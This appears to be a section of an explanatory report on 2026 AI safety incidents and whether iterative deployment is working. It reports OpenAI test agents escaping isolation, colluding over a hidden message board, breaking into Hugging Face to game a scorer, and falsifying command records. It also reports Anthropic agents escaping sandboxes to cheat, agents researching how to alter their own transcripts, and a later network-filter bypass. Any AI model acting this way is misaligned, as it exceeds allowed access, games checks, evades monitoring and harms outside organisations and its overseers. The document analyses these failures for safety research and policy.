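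These cases are hard to tell apart. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore wanted to act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Good behaviour by current models can't provide that evidence if it is equally likely in both cases. Failures can be more informative, because developers can watch whether their corrections last. In 2026 the laboratories had several serious failures to learn from.

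### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, away from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

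OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't help them.

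OpenAI's timeline shows how long the problem had been developing:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI blocks one route and rebuilds the affected system |
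| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The moderates had expected failures to appear in mild forms first, and these did. The first note came 60 days before the break-in. The agents were also clumsy at falsifying records, much as Kulveit had imagined an early deceiver would be. More than 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of a command, but Greenblatt (2026) wrote that all the ones the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

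The moderates had also expected developers to notice such failures and correct the cause, which OpenAI did badly. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They closed the security hole they knew about, but the agents found another way through on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

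OpenAI later looked for the cause in training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Impossible tasks seem to have made this behaviour worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

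In response to these findings, OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training might remove only the visible signs of an inclination to cheat and leave the inclination itself, a problem Yudkowsky raised about training away failures. OpenAI's report is not enough to tell whether it does.

### What iterative deployment missed

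The main model in the attack was for internal use only, so OpenAI could not have learned about the problem from customers. Both OpenAI and DeepMind had argued that releasing models helps developers because users find problems that developers miss. That argument doesn't apply to a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI protected its private tests less well than its products, even though testing a model privately before release is usually the cautious choice.

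When OpenAI repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of breaking out, about 200 would do so. If safeguards cut that chance to 0.01%, the expected number would fall to two, but the chance of at least one breaking out would still be about 86%. Even one can matter, because a single agent set up the main message board in July, and the others found it and joined in.

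OpenAI had also run these tests without its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that models write out as they work. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. Still, nobody was reading the agents' reasoning, in which they described quite openly what they were doing.

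The incident also shows why smooth growth in capability may not be enough for developers to predict behaviour. OpenAI described the main model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, yet Greenblatt attributed only about 5% of the activity to Sol. That figure isn't adjusted for how many agents of each model OpenAI was running, but it fits Shah's warning that a model's motives can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. The agents could also do things together that none of them could have done alone, so tests of single agents would have underestimated the danger.

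### Pauses and further incidents

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It isolated the main model, paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. It began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

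Other companies had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

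OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, but the company held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

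Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a stronger response than the companies gave in 2025, when they released models they knew sometimes cheated on tasks. It is also what Shah had hoped for, since a company gave up a valuable product, at least for a time, because of test results.

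### The case that iteration is working

On the optimistic reading, 2026 went roughly as the moderates predicted. AI systems failed badly before they could cause a global catastrophe, people found out, and the companies changed how they trained and tested models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of new models and that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed a letter warning about AI-powered cyberattacks.

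OpenAI also gave outsiders unusual access. The METR and Redwood researchers, who were unpaid, read about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, its planned corrections and nearly everything before 7 July or after 13 July. It could also remove confidential material. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

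For this reading to be right, the same kinds of failure have to become rarer in later and more capable models. Developers would need to show this with tests they had not used in training and under the conditions in which they run their agents. A fall in reported incidents would not be enough. Suppose monitors catch 80 incidents out of 100 one year and 20 the next. The real number has fallen to 25 if they still catch 80% of incidents, but it is still 100 if they now catch only 20%.

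Companies would also have to react sooner. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first internal sighting and the attack, enough time to investigate if the right people had known. A reaction that slow would do more harm as AI speeds up research.

### The case that it isn't

The pessimistic reading rests on failures that followed a correction. Agents found another way out on the day OpenAI rebuilt its system in July, and an agent got around a network control again in September, less than a month after OpenAI had announced stricter ones. The September incident was reportedly much less serious, and OpenAI stopped the run. But it suggests that OpenAI had not trained its models to respect such limits reliably, as does what OpenAI reportedly found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

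Monitoring may also get harder. In July the agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, which are much of the evidence investigators have. METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but Platformer quotes them admitting that they could not rule it out. This weakness will matter more if companies hand over alignment research to AI as planned. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI wrote that it will need AI systems to work on alignment alongside its staff to make enough progress.

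According to Platformer, Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. This is a personal judgement, as there is no scale for measuring how close an attack comes to a takeover. The agents were still mainly trying to pass a test, but they cooperated for days and falsified records in pursuit of something nobody had asked for. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a person had done them, and argues that it deserves more attention.

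Competition limits how long a company can take to respond. OpenAI said that its security work had come at significant cost and had delayed its research. In a separate post, OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" and promises to hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but the author thought wider measures were also necessary. The pauses show that companies will accept some delay without waiting for their rivals to do the same, but not what a company would do if a correction took a year and its competitors carried on.

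Repeated accidents alone would not establish the pessimistic reading. The July attack is a poor test of whether alignment is fundamentally hard, because OpenAI had left out safeguards it already had. A better test is whether models still break out when developers have trained them specifically not to and use all of their safeguards. It would be worse still if independent investigators found misbehaviour that the monitors had stopped detecting, or if companies could neither fix the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra nor wait, and so began releasing models with it.
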